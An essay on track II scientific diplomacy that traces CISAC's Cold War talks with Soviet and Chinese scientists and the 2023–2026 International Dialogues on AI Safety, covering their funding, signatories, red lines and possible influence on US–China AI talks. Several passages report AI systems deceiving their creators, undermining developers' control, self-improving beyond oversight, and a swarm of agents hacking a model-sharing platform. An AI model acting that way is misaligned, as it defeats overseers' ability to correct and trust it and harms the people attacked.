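Evgeny Velikhov, a plasma physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy, took over the Soviet counterpart committee in 1982. He also advised the Central Committee on advanced weapons. Around 1980 he had taken part in a review that rejected a Soviet scheme for missile interceptors in orbit, so he already knew the technical case against Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative when Reagan announced it in March 1983.

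Early that year Velikhov and Garwin discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons at a meeting of the two academies' committees. In August the Soviet government stopped testing them and proposed a treaty at the United Nations. In *Arms Control Physics* (1989), the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel says he believes the discussions helped persuade the Soviet government to act. He adds that the Soviet draft drew heavily on a model treaty that Garwin and Kurt Gottfried of Cornell University had developed with the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group.

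This is probably the best evidence that CISAC's Soviet talks influenced a decision, since the participants, the topic and the timing all fit. But Soviet officials could also have learned of the model treaty from the campaign group.

Velikhov became much more influential when his friend Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, because he could then take ideas straight to the Soviet leader.

### How American seismologists reached a Soviet test site

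The 1963 test-ban treaty left underground tests legal, partly because American weapons laboratories argued that seismometers outside the Soviet Union could not tell a small explosion from an earthquake. In August 1985 Gorbachev halted Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, saying it could not verify the halt. At a conference in Copenhagen that autumn, Velikhov told von Hippel that the Soviet Union might let foreigners install seismometers around its main test site, in Kazakhstan.

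Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was also working on a similar idea. He wanted private scientists to monitor the main test sites in both countries. In early 1986 he tried diplomatic channels. Cochran (2026) recalls in *Thomas B. Cochran Oral History* that a Soviet diplomat insisted he also call on Reagan to join the moratorium, which ruined the proposal. He then telephoned Jeremy Stone, the head of the Federation of American Scientists, to ask how to talk to Soviet scientists. Stone invited him to a meeting with a Soviet Academy delegation in Virginia that March, where the idea was well received.

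In April von Hippel visited Moscow with Parliamentarians Global Action, an international group of legislators that had its own monitoring plan. The Soviet foreign minister exchanged polite statements with them, but von Hippel did not see what the meeting had achieved, so he suggested going to see Velikhov. Velikhov began by asking whether they had any good ideas. They agreed to hold a workshop in Moscow the following month.

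Cochran's plan had an advantage at the workshop because it did not need the Reagan administration's support. He and the NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, had briefed the State Department beforehand, which neither endorsed the trip nor told them not to go. The project used a monitoring design by Jack Evernden of the US Geological Survey, and the parliamentarians had recruited its scientific director. Velikhov signed the agreement for the Soviet Academy and DeWind for the NRDC. Each side would set up three stations around the other's main test site.

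It is not entirely clear how much authority Velikhov had to sign. In a talk the next year, *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, Cochran (1987) said that Velikhov had government approval for the basic idea by 28 May. In 2026 Cochran said that Velikhov never got all the permissions he needed. In early July the American team arrived in Moscow with 20 tons of equipment and learned that it could not go to the area. Cochran and a Soviet academician then drafted a memorandum stating that the research did not require recording nuclear tests, and the team soon left for Kazakhstan.

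The seismologists set up their first station on 9 July. The Central Committee endorsed the agreement the same day and put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side, according to the National Security Archive's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986). The foreign minister and five other senior figures had sent the committee a memo about it two weeks earlier. The party leadership therefore approved the project only after Velikhov had committed the Academy to it and the Americans had arrived.

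The project affected American politics within weeks. On 8 August Representative Edward Markey showed the first seismogram on the floor of the House, which voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet moratorium continued. *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025) also connects the demonstration to Congress's decision in 1992 to end testing and to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996. This connection is harder to establish, because the Cold War ended in the meantime and the writers took part in the project. But there is also evidence from an opponent, a Pentagon aide who admitted that the administration had made verification its main public objection to a test ban and complained that the NRDC was out to undermine that objection.

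CISAC's meetings had given Velikhov practice in discussing arms control with Americans, but the committee did not propose, negotiate or pay for the project. Velikhov also knew American scientists from Pugwash and from visits to Princeton's fusion laboratory. Von Hippel had met him at a physicians' conference in 1983, and Cochran reached him through Stone and von Hippel.

CISAC's privacy rules would also have made such a project nearly useless, because a confidential report to the Reagan administration, which did not want a test ban, would probably have changed nothing. The project worked because reporters and members of Congress could see Americans taking readings near a Soviet test site. The Soviet Central Committee ordered a *Pravda* interview with Velikhov and a television report from a station.

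An eminent scientist was essential on the Soviet side, where the plan met strong opposition in the Politburo. On the American side, Cochran had spent ten years fighting a nuclear reactor project and thought nobody would listen to an environmentalist about weapons. He brought a workable plan, and the NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks.

Both governments restricted the seismologists' work. After Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, officers came to switch off the Kazakh stations around each test. The Reagan administration told Soviet seismologists that they could visit the proposed stations in Nevada only if they first watched an American nuclear test. If they declined, they could stay in the country for seven days.

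### A laureate arranges a lunch in Beijing

CISAC's talks with China began through particle physics. Panofsky was the Chinese government's official adviser on a new collider in Beijing, and during a visit in May 1988 he proposed a dialogue on arms control. About thirty Chinese scientists and analysts came to hear him. He had called the guest list "somewhat frightening" in his diary because it included Yu Min, the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb, and others who had worked on nuclear weapons. But Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of the weapons programme, stayed away, and Panofsky suspected that the decision was Zhu's.

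The Chinese American physicist T. D. Lee, who shared the 1957 Nobel Prize, arranged for Panofsky to have lunch with Zhu the next day. He also wrote to Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who still had influence over defence policy, to vouch for Panofsky and ask that Zhu take part. This is almost exactly what convenors hope a laureate will do. Lee was also an old friend of Zhu's, an advantage few laureates share. In 1946 the Nationalist government had sent them both to the United States in a small group of students to learn how to make atomic bombs.

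Zhu promised to do his best, and he obtained clearance from the Central Military Commission, which controls China's armed forces. The first formal meeting took place in Beijing on 7 and 8 October 1988. Zhu did not attend, but Hu Side, one of the six Chinese participants, later wrote that they reported to Zhu every night and that Zhu suggested what to ask and what opinions to express. Panofsky, who didn't know this, tried to tell Zhu at the closing banquet how the talks had gone and found him uninterested in the details.

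The participants discussed weapons in space, limits on nuclear tests, and what China might do if the superpowers made deep cuts. Hu doubted the value of a treaty banning tests above 10 kilotons, because the hardest part of a hydrogen bomb to develop is the first stage, which usually yields less than that. In private conversations, Chinese participants also told the Americans that their government had softened its conditions for joining arms-control negotiations, which they might not have said if they had expected it to be published.

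The killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989 interrupted the dialogue. It resumed in California in October 1991 with Zhu leading the Chinese delegation, by then called the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control. All its members were government employees. In 1988, a member of the Chinese side had raised the concern that scientists who took government money for the talks would not be speaking independently. Panofsky replied that he had dealt with the same imbalance in the Soviet talks and still found them valuable.

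Panofsky and Garwin thought the dialogue had influenced Chinese policy. Panofsky believed it helped persuade China to stop claiming a right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions, for uses such as excavation. Garwin credited it with China's signing the test-ban treaty in 1996. But He Zuoxiu, a Chinese participant who had defended such explosions, said he changed his mind because of the pollution they would cause, not because of anything Panofsky said. Wang could not settle the matter because the relevant Chinese archives are mostly closed.

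Chinese weapons scientists also had a military use for early news of American intentions. Zhu and his colleagues expected the United States to push for a complete test ban, and in 1986 and again in 1992 they persuaded their government to speed up its tests before a ban came. There is firmer evidence that the dialogue helped create Chinese expertise. Zhu expanded the staff working on arms control before the California meeting, and he helped make the field a branch of applied physics with its own students.

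### The Cox Report and the glossary

The dialogue also led to more practical cooperation. According to Garwin, CISAC's meetings with the Chinese group first brought together experts from the two countries' nuclear laboratories. In the 1990s the laboratories began their own programme, in which American weapons laboratories supplied sensors and computers to help China protect and track its nuclear material.

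In 1999 a congressional committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets. Di Capua (1999), of Livermore, points out in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* that part of the report's first volume covered contacts between three American laboratories and the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. Hu Side was one of the academy's leaders. The laboratories' programme ended the same year. In 2017 the Chinese government still wanted an apology and an acknowledgement that the earlier cooperation had been legal before it would cooperate more widely on nuclear arms control. Republicans in Congress refused.

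The accusations also disrupted the academies' dialogue, but it survived. Its members mostly exchanged arguments, which are harder to portray as a technology leak than a shipment of sensors is, and CISAC had kept the American government informed throughout.

In 2006 the two groups decided to compile a glossary because they often understood the same term differently. Garwin and Hu helped guide the work. The National Academy of Sciences' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*, published in 2008, has about 1,000 terms. Most needed only an agreed translation. The two groups wrote common definitions for others, and if a term had different meanings, such as one for soldiers and another for diplomats, they explained each.

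The glossary was a departure from CISAC's usual privacy, and the US Department of Energy paid for the American work on it. According to the National Academies, it led to an official glossary that the United States, China, France, Russia and Britain presented at a 2015 conference on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. No other result of the Chinese dialogue is as easy to follow from an unofficial meeting into a government document, although the claim comes from one of the organisations involved. (American and Chinese experts later tried the same approach with AI terms.)

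Agreeing on vocabulary did not get the American and Chinese governments to negotiate. CGSR (2020), a security research centre at Livermore, reviewed two decades of unofficial talks between the two countries on nuclear weapons and reported frustration that China would not agree to an official dialogue.

### Whom academy membership protected

Sakharov had about as much scientific standing as a Soviet citizen could have. He helped design the hydrogen bomb and belonged to the Soviet Academy, and in 1972 the American academy elected him a foreign associate. Von Hippel and colleagues think his weapons work won him unusual latitude as a dissident, but he was still exiled, and the American academy's suspension of joint workshops did not free him. He returned to Moscow under Gorbachev, in time for an international forum that Velikhov had organised for February 1987. Von Hippel and colleagues believe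 that planning for the forum put overwhelming pressure on the Politburo to let him come back. If so, he was helped by the government's wish to impress foreign scientists and by a colleague whom Gorbachev listened to.

Velikhov's own circle was safer. In 1986 he and several colleagues published a book on how the Soviet Union could defeat American missile defences in space, using only rough calculations and published descriptions of the weapons. Citizens wrote letters demanding that the scientists be prosecuted for giving away secrets, but the government ignored the letters. The scientists' rank may have protected them, but they were also supporting Gorbachev's policy.

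Few critics could plausibly accuse the Americans in CISAC's talks of going behind their government's back, largely because of their careers in government. Lew Allen, for example, had run the National Security Agency before he became the Air Force's chief of staff. The State Department also briefed CISAC's delegation before its first formal meeting in Beijing, and the American ambassador encouraged the talks and advised Panofsky on how to chair them.

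## The International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023 to 2026

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) could not rely, as CISAC did, on a generation of scientists who had worked for presidents. Four professors called the first meeting, in October 2023. China and the West were each represented by one Turing laureate and one other senior computer scientist. The laureates were Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal. The other two were Ya-Qin Zhang, who had been president of the Chinese internet company Baidu before becoming founding dean of an AI research institute at Tsinghua, and Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley.

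IDAIS also works much more publicly than CISAC did. It had held five meetings by mid-2026, and participants signed and published a consensus statement at each.

### Who organises the dialogues and who pays

CHAI's press release credits the four scientists with convening the first meeting, but other people seem to have done most of the practical work. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (FAR.AI Staff, 2023), FAR.AI organised and facilitated it in partnership with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop the event and later founded the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), as FAR.AI recounts in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Early Pugwash divided its labour similarly, and Joseph Rotblat and a few colleagues did the work that Bertrand Russell had tired of.

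Heide is a specialist in Chinese policy, not a computer scientist. FAR.AI's profile, *Fynn Heide*, lists a degree in politics, philosophy and economics, and several research jobs on Chinese data, technology and AI policy. Having a policy specialist in charge partly answers the complaint that eminent scientists don't know which office to approach, at least in Beijing.

The organisers say little in public about why they want famous participants. IDAIS describes its purpose as bringing together "senior scientists from around the world" to reduce extreme risks. The Safe AI Forum introduces its events with the words "Bringing scientists together" and says its wider aim is collaboration among "key global actors".

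In a guide published on the same day that CHAI announced the first statement, Guest, Heide and Aird expected much of a dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately to the organisations they belong to. If so, a dean or laboratory director is worth inviting because they can influence an institution, even if the public doesn't know their name. Yao and Zhang fit this description well. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed three of the later statements, was an emeritus professor who had left Google, so he probably contributed more through his reputation than through any institution.

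IDAIS depends on private donors, and SAIF says it takes no money from AI companies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page records a $500,000 gift from the investor Jaan Tallinn in 2024. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists $300,000 for IDAIS in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The largest sum came through Open Philanthropy, which recommended two grants to SAIF totalling $1,167,513, according to Good Ventures. Those two grants were for SAIF's policy work in general, so it is unclear how much of the roughly $2.1 million total went to the dialogues.

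Having several donors avoids the dependence on one patron that hurt Pugwash. Guest and colleagues cited Cyrus Eaton's money as a warning and advised organisers to find funders without strong ties to a political party or to a hawkish or dovish foreign policy. IDAIS seems to have followed this advice, though a sceptic could object that much of the money comes from people who already think advanced AI is dangerous. Open Philanthropy made its grants under a programme on potential risks from advanced AI. In 2024, Tallinn also gave $4 million to Mila, the Montreal institute Bengio founded.

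### Five meetings, from Ditchley Park to London

The first participants met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, in October 2023. They published their statement on the last day of the month, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. (The two events are easy to confuse. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* places the dialogue at Bletchley as well.)

CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the full text of the statement. The signatories asked governments to require developers to register all models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to submit to independent audits. They also asked governments to define red lines and shut down any system that crossed one, but did not say what the lines should be. They called on leading developers to spend at least a third of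 their AI research budgets on safety.

In the same press release, Russell says that developers who can't demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Yao speaks more mildly of working together as a global community, although both men had signed the same demands. CHAI reports a hope of informing talks between governments but no meeting with officials.

SAIF held the second dialogue in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 with the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), whose founding chairman, HongJiang Zhang, had signed at Ditchley Park. Guest and colleagues describe BAAI as a quasi-governmental organisation that builds advanced models with money from the central and city governments. This time the participants specified their red lines. As FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) summarises them, nobody should develop an AI system that can:

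- copy or improve itself autonomously;
- seek power;
- deceive its creators;
- enable people to build weapons of mass destruction;
- conduct cyberattacks.

On the second day the scientists presented this proposal to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but does not name them or their ministries.

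The third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, was about how to enforce the red lines. The Berggruen Institute, which publishes Noema, hosted it with SAIF. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the participants made three proposals:

- National AI safety authorities should agree internationally on how to prepare for emergencies, with incident reports, warning thresholds and contingency plans.
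- Developers should have to present a strong argument that a model is safe before they deploy it, if its capabilities exceed a set threshold.
- Researchers should find ways for states to check the safety claims of developers, and perhaps of other states.

The scientists then presented the statement to a group of policy experts that included former heads of state.

SAIF held the fourth round in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, in partnership with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean. The round focused on deception by AI systems, and the signatories warned that some systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. They asked governments to require safety tests before and after deployment, and called for an international body to coordinate red lines that states could verify. IDAIS reports that the scientists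 then met senior Chinese officials and technology executives, whom it again does not name.

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. SAIF co-hosted it with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose director, Robert Trager, had signed the three previous statements. A month earlier, Heide had taken a SAIF delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua to discuss AI safety.

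The full London text is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). It mainly calls on states to recognise a common threat from the spread of AI capabilities for cyberattacks and biological misuse, and to commit to preventing it. The signatories expected people with very few resources to gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. They also asked for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) mentions governance experts among the participants but no meeting with officials.

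Heide does not always follow the guide he co-wrote. Guest and colleagues recommended neutral places such as Singapore or Switzerland, but two of SAIF's four meetings have been in China. That may have been worth it, since senior Chinese officials presumably find it easier to attend a session at home than abroad.

The guide also advised organisers to spend little time on military uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, because national security encourages people to see one country's gain as another's loss. The London participants still wrote much of their statement about cyberattacks. They avoided this problem by discussing criminals, terrorists and lone individuals, whom both governments have reason to fear, and not what the governments might do to each other.

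### Who signed and who was there

IDAIS publishes its signatories' names, usually with their posts. The table counts each person once, by the main post listed. Scientists include students, heads of public research institutes, and university professors, even professors who have founded companies. The organisers are staff of FAR.AI and SAIF, plus the president of the Berggruen Institute. "Other" covers people from standards bodies, a Chinese state research academy and an AI safety consultancy, as well as a few with no listed post.

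| Round | Turing laureates | Other scientists | Governance scholars | Current or former officials | Company staff | Organisers | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, 2023 | 2 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 19 |
| Beijing, 2024 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 24 |
| Venice, 2024 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 31 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 32 |

The organisers' records differ on a few names, so any of these totals could be off by one or two. The Venice list, for example, leaves out Ya-Qin Zhang, who co-convened the meeting. The table omits London because Tsinghua's reports name only the four founders among the London signatories.

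The number of scientists, including laureates, was 13 every time, so all the growth came from other groups. The scientists' share fell from about two-thirds at Ditchley Park to about two-fifths in Shanghai. Of the 32 signatories in Shanghai, 21 had signed an earlier statement. Six people signed all four: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Heide and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI. Gleave also sits on SAIF's board, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*.

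Signing a statement does not prove that someone took part in the discussion. Bengio signed the Shanghai statement, but IDAIS does not name him among the prominent attendees. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended but is not listed as a signatory. FAR.AI counts Hinton among the participants in Beijing and Venice without saying whether he was there in person.

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and UN human rights commissioner, joined the Venice meeting on its second day. By then the scientists had largely finished the statement, so she seems to have endorsed a text she had little or no part in writing. Her signature shows that an experienced politician found the proposals reasonable, but it adds nothing to the scientific case for them.

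The signatory lists are weak evidence of whether the anchors gave anyone political cover. Xin Chen, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, signed three of the first four statements alongside Bengio and Yao, which may have been easier than signing alone. The Chinese company staff who signed in Beijing were guests of a state-funded institute, which probably reassured their employers at least as much as an anchor's foreign prize did. None of the announcements shows that anyone would have stayed away without the laureates.

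### What the former officials and policy scholars added

Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, who directs an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua, first signed in Beijing. They resemble the participants whom the track II handbooks recommend much more than most computer scientists do. Both belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that represents China abroad and advises its government. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls them key policy entrepreneurs with strong government connections, but says the same of Yao. It finds the association's claim of government support credible but the exact relationship unclear.

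Meetings with officials first appear in the announcements for the Beijing round, when Fu and Xue joined. The two may have arranged those meetings, but the round was also the first in China and the first with a state-funded host, BAAI, which could have invited the officials itself. A chief executive might also have come for Hinton or Bengio. Nobody can tell which of these explanations is right without an account from someone who sent or accepted an invitation.

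The content of the statements also changed. At Ditchley Park the signatories concentrated on what each government should require of its own developers, although they also wanted an international process. By Venice they were describing agreements between national authorities in some detail. A conference needs diplomats and lawyers for that kind of work, and Fu, Xue, Hadfield and Trager all signed in Venice. Such agreements would also have been a natural next step for the scientists, because red lines are of little use without enforcement.

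Robinson brought political fame and experience of international organisations, but she did not become a regular participant and is not on the Shanghai list.

Chinese officials heard the IDAIS scientists' case in person twice, but there is no published sign that anyone in Washington did. None of the IDAIS announcements reports a meeting with a serving American official. Some American signatories did know government well, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the Carnegie Endowment's president and a former justice of the California Supreme Court, who signed in Venice.

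Company representation is similarly unbalanced. The lists identify only one signatory as an employee of an American AI developer, Sam Bowman of Anthropic, but include staff of four Chinese AI companies: Zhipu, ByteDance, RealAI and StepFun. This is worrying for anyone who hopes IDAIS will influence the most advanced models, because American companies build most of them.

### What became of the Beijing red lines

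The Beijing red lines are a fairly good test of whether the dialogues' proposals become government policy, because they were specific and the scientists presented them directly to officials. The first sign that governments did not adopt them is that IDAIS participants kept pressing the issue. They worked on enforcement in Venice in September 2024, and in July 2025, sixteen months after Beijing, the Shanghai signatories were still calling for red lines and an international body to oversee them.

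The London statement does not use the term. Its nearest equivalent is the set of capability thresholds for cyberattacks. In Beijing the scientists had wanted a ban on developing systems that could conduct cyberattacks, whereas in London they accepted that such systems existed and asked for tests, delays and restrictions on access. This was a retreat, though perhaps a sensible one, because a government can more easily delay a release than forbid a capability that also helps defenders find flaws in their own software.

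Meanwhile, developers had crossed some of the lines. The Beijing signatories wanted to prohibit systems able to deceive their creators. In Shanghai, many of the same people cited evidence that some systems already tried to undermine their developers' control. By the London meeting, frontier systems could carry out attacks that once took specialists weeks.

The US and Chinese governments did reach one agreement about limits on AI during this period. Official talks in May 2024 led later that year to an agreement on the importance of keeping nuclear weapons under human control, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The talks came two months after the Beijing dialogue, but nuclear command was not among the Beijing red lines. Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua, was also discussing nuclear command when he called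 in May 2026 for red lines acceptable to both countries. Chinese experts' use of the phrase "red lines" does not mean that they got it from IDAIS or wanted the same prohibitions.

Ya-Qin Zhang made the strongest claim of influence, saying at the time of the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference in writing policies and regulations. Zhang was in a position to hear about this, but he was also a founder of the dialogues, and FAR.AI's report does not identify any such policy or regulation. A Chinese draft rule that cited the Beijing text or clearly borrowed from it would make his claim much more persuasive.

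The idea spread among people who already knew each other. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* includes Gleave and two other IDAIS signatories, Tang Jie of Zhipu and Brian Tse of the AI safety consultancy Concordia AI. IDAIS participants also help run a scientific exchange in Singapore that is closer to a government than IDAIS is. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists fourteen members of the exchange's steering committee, including an official of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Eight of the fourteen had signed at least one IDAIS statement, and Zhou Bowen had attended the Shanghai dialogue.

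Such overlap gives officials more chances to hear an idea, perhaps from more than one person. It is weak evidence that IDAIS caused anything, because Singapore's organisers would probably have invited Bengio, Yao and Russell to an exchange on AI safety even without IDAIS.

### The London statement and the US–China talks

Donald Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026, less than four weeks after the London dialogue ended. China's foreign ministry then announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to stop powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reproduces remarks in which he spoke of a protocol on best practices for doing this.

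This closely resembles the London text, in which the scientists had also written about "proliferation" and "non-state actors" and said that the United States and China bore a particular responsibility for coordinating. Someone who saw only the two texts and their dates might conclude that the scientists had supplied the agenda.

The texts differ in substance, however. The London signatories worried about the spread of capabilities and wanted governments to write testing and delays into a legal compact because they thought voluntary commitments were not enough. Bessent worried about who might get hold of the models themselves. He praised American companies for cooperating voluntarily and warned against stifling innovation. The shared vocabulary consists of two phrases that security officials have used for decades about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

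The statement also had no obvious route to Bessent. The detailed wording came from the American side, and IDAIS has no reported meetings with American officials. The official Chinese announcement gave no agenda. Tsinghua AIR's report of the London text is dated 27 May, almost two weeks after the summit. A participant could have passed a copy to a negotiator earlier, but there is no evidence that anyone did.

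A common cause is more likely. Anthropic's Mythos model had changed many people's expectations of what advanced AI could do, and ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* credits it with suddenly returning AI safety to the two governments' agenda. The London signatories probably had Mythos in mind when they wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Researchers at a Chinese foreign-policy institute named the model in an essay published the day Trump's visit began.

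Other experts were making the same argument. On 12 May Xiao Qian, a colleague of Sun's at Tsinghua, warned that non-state actors could gain the ability to mount cyber and biological attacks, and recommended that the two countries cooperate on narrow risks they clearly shared. Xiao may have heard this argument from Tsinghua's IDAIS participants or reached it independently, as many people did that spring. The only links between the London statement and the government talks are their similar timing and vocabulary.

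The match is much weaker than the one between the 1983 Soviet draft treaty on anti-satellite weapons and the American model that Richard Garwin helped write. A comparable match for IDAIS would be a negotiating paper that repeated an unusual proposal from London, such as delayed releases under a legal compact.

Bessent said in May that the official talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but he did not tell reporters that the dialogue existed until 20 September, when he said its next meeting might be two months away. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the United States also proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

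In Venice, IDAIS participants had asked for incident reporting, and in London for sharing information about cyber threats, so this proposal resembles their work too. But governments have used hotlines for decades, and in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which gave both countries a new reason to want one. The London signatories also thought it essential to involve the private sector, but Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the American proposal left it out.

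## What scientific standing does in Beijing: Andrew Yao, Zheng Nanning and Geoffrey Hinton's 2025 visit

Every meeting with serving officials that IDAIS has reported took place in China. This may be partly because senior scientists there already work for state-run universities and laboratories. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes academics as one of the main channels for policy ideas in China and says that many of them advise senior Communist Party leaders.

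### From academician to adviser

China's national academies of science and engineering together have roughly two thousand Chinese members. Membership doesn't come with a seat in government, and most members have probably never briefed a minister. But it helps them win posts that put them in contact with officials, such as directing a state laboratory, running a school at a leading university or sitting on a ministry's expert committee. University presidents are generally party officials, according to Singer and colleagues, so even a dean reports to someone who answers to the party.

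Expert committees can introduce ideas into official documents. In 2021 a committee advising the science ministry published ethical norms for AI, including a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The Carnegie Endowment considers this the first hint that concerns about the safety of advanced AI were entering Chinese policy discussions, but cautions that a text from one ministry did not necessarily express the leadership's view. The committee's chair was Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy, so experts can have this kind of influence without being eminent scientists.

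The state also benefits from the scientists' names. It holds the World AI Conference in Shanghai every July, and China Daily's *Who they are* (2025) advertised 12 winners of the Turing Award, Fields Medal or Nobel Prize and more than 80 academicians among that year's guests. Academicians also have easy access to state media. China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026) is an interview with Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering about the risks of AI agents, printed with a note that the views weren't necessarily the newspaper's.

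### Andrew Yao's standing

Yao was born in Shanghai, grew up in Taiwan and made his career in the United States. In 2004 he left Princeton University for Tsinghua. He later gave up his American citizenship, and in 2017 the Chinese Academy of Sciences changed his status from foreign member to full academician. He is China's only Turing laureate. He won the prize for work on the theory of computation, so he has less first-hand knowledge of neural networks than Hinton or Bengio.

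Yao is dean of both the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS) and the newer College of AI at Tsinghua, according to IIIS. He also has a post at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. IIIS houses the Yao Class, an undergraduate programme whose graduates have gone on to some of China's leading AI start-ups and research institutions. He therefore has former students in many of the organisations that a dialogue on AI safety is meant to influence.

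In June 2024, twenty years after Yao's return, Xi Jinping sent him a public letter praising his work. The letter didn't endorse Yao's views on AI risk, but he had already signed two IDAIS statements, evidently without losing the leadership's favour.

Less than a month after the letter, Yao told the World AI Conference that people had found a way to create a new and far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He had given similar warnings for years, to both Chinese and foreign audiences. In 2024 he wrote an article in *Science* with Xue, Bengio and others about systems that could escape human control for good. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), in which the American AI safety group MIRI collected statements by Chinese officials and scientists, quotes him as saying in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will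 deceive people".

### What his presence can do for a younger colleague

If a dean or party secretary questions whether a young Chinese researcher should sign a statement with foreigners, the researcher can reply that an academician whom Xi has praised in public also signed it. Tsinghua has also made signing easier to defend by proudly announcing the London declaration on its website, with a photograph of Yao and the other founders.

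Yao's rank, his blunt speeches, Xi's letter and the university's publicity are all on record, but the idea that his standing protects younger Chinese participants is an inference. None of them has said publicly that Yao's signature made it safe to attend, and nobody has shown that an institution gave permission because of him. Tsinghua or the host institute may have approved the trip anyway, in which case his presence would have been reassuring but unnecessary.

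Such cover would also be limited to what Yao himself has said. A student who repeats his warning about deception is fairly safe, but one who criticises the government's own use of AI could not cite him. The cover also would not help outside China. A letter from Xi is no help to a Chinese researcher applying for an American visa, and it may even make an American participant more nervous about being photographed with Yao.

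### Zheng Nanning's lecture to the Politburo

Scientists reach the top of the party most directly through study sessions of the Politburo, the 24 officials who lead the party. The party chooses a topic and invites an expert to lecture, and Xi then gives his own remarks. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured at the second such session on AI. Gao Wen, who lectured at the first in 2018, belonged to the same academy.

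Zheng also runs a state laboratory for combining human and machine intelligence, according to an account of a later speech in *WAIC2025：AI加速重构产业生态* (Song and Chen, 2025). He was not known as a campaigner on AI risk, and convenors of safety dialogues had not relied on his name. His invitation suggests that the party may prefer a different sort of eminent scientist from those who sign international statements.

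The official summary of the session referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor AI, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. It is unclear how much of this came from Zheng, because the party published no text of his lecture and its officials could have written the passage on risk without him.

Three months later Zheng gave a keynote at the World AI Conference. One slide was about safety, according to *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter by the consultancy Concordia AI, whose staff attended the opening. Zheng said AI was beginning to show an ability to improve itself. Once it controlled its own training, he said, it would develop faster and might "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that a company or country that rushed to deploy AI might gain a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight.

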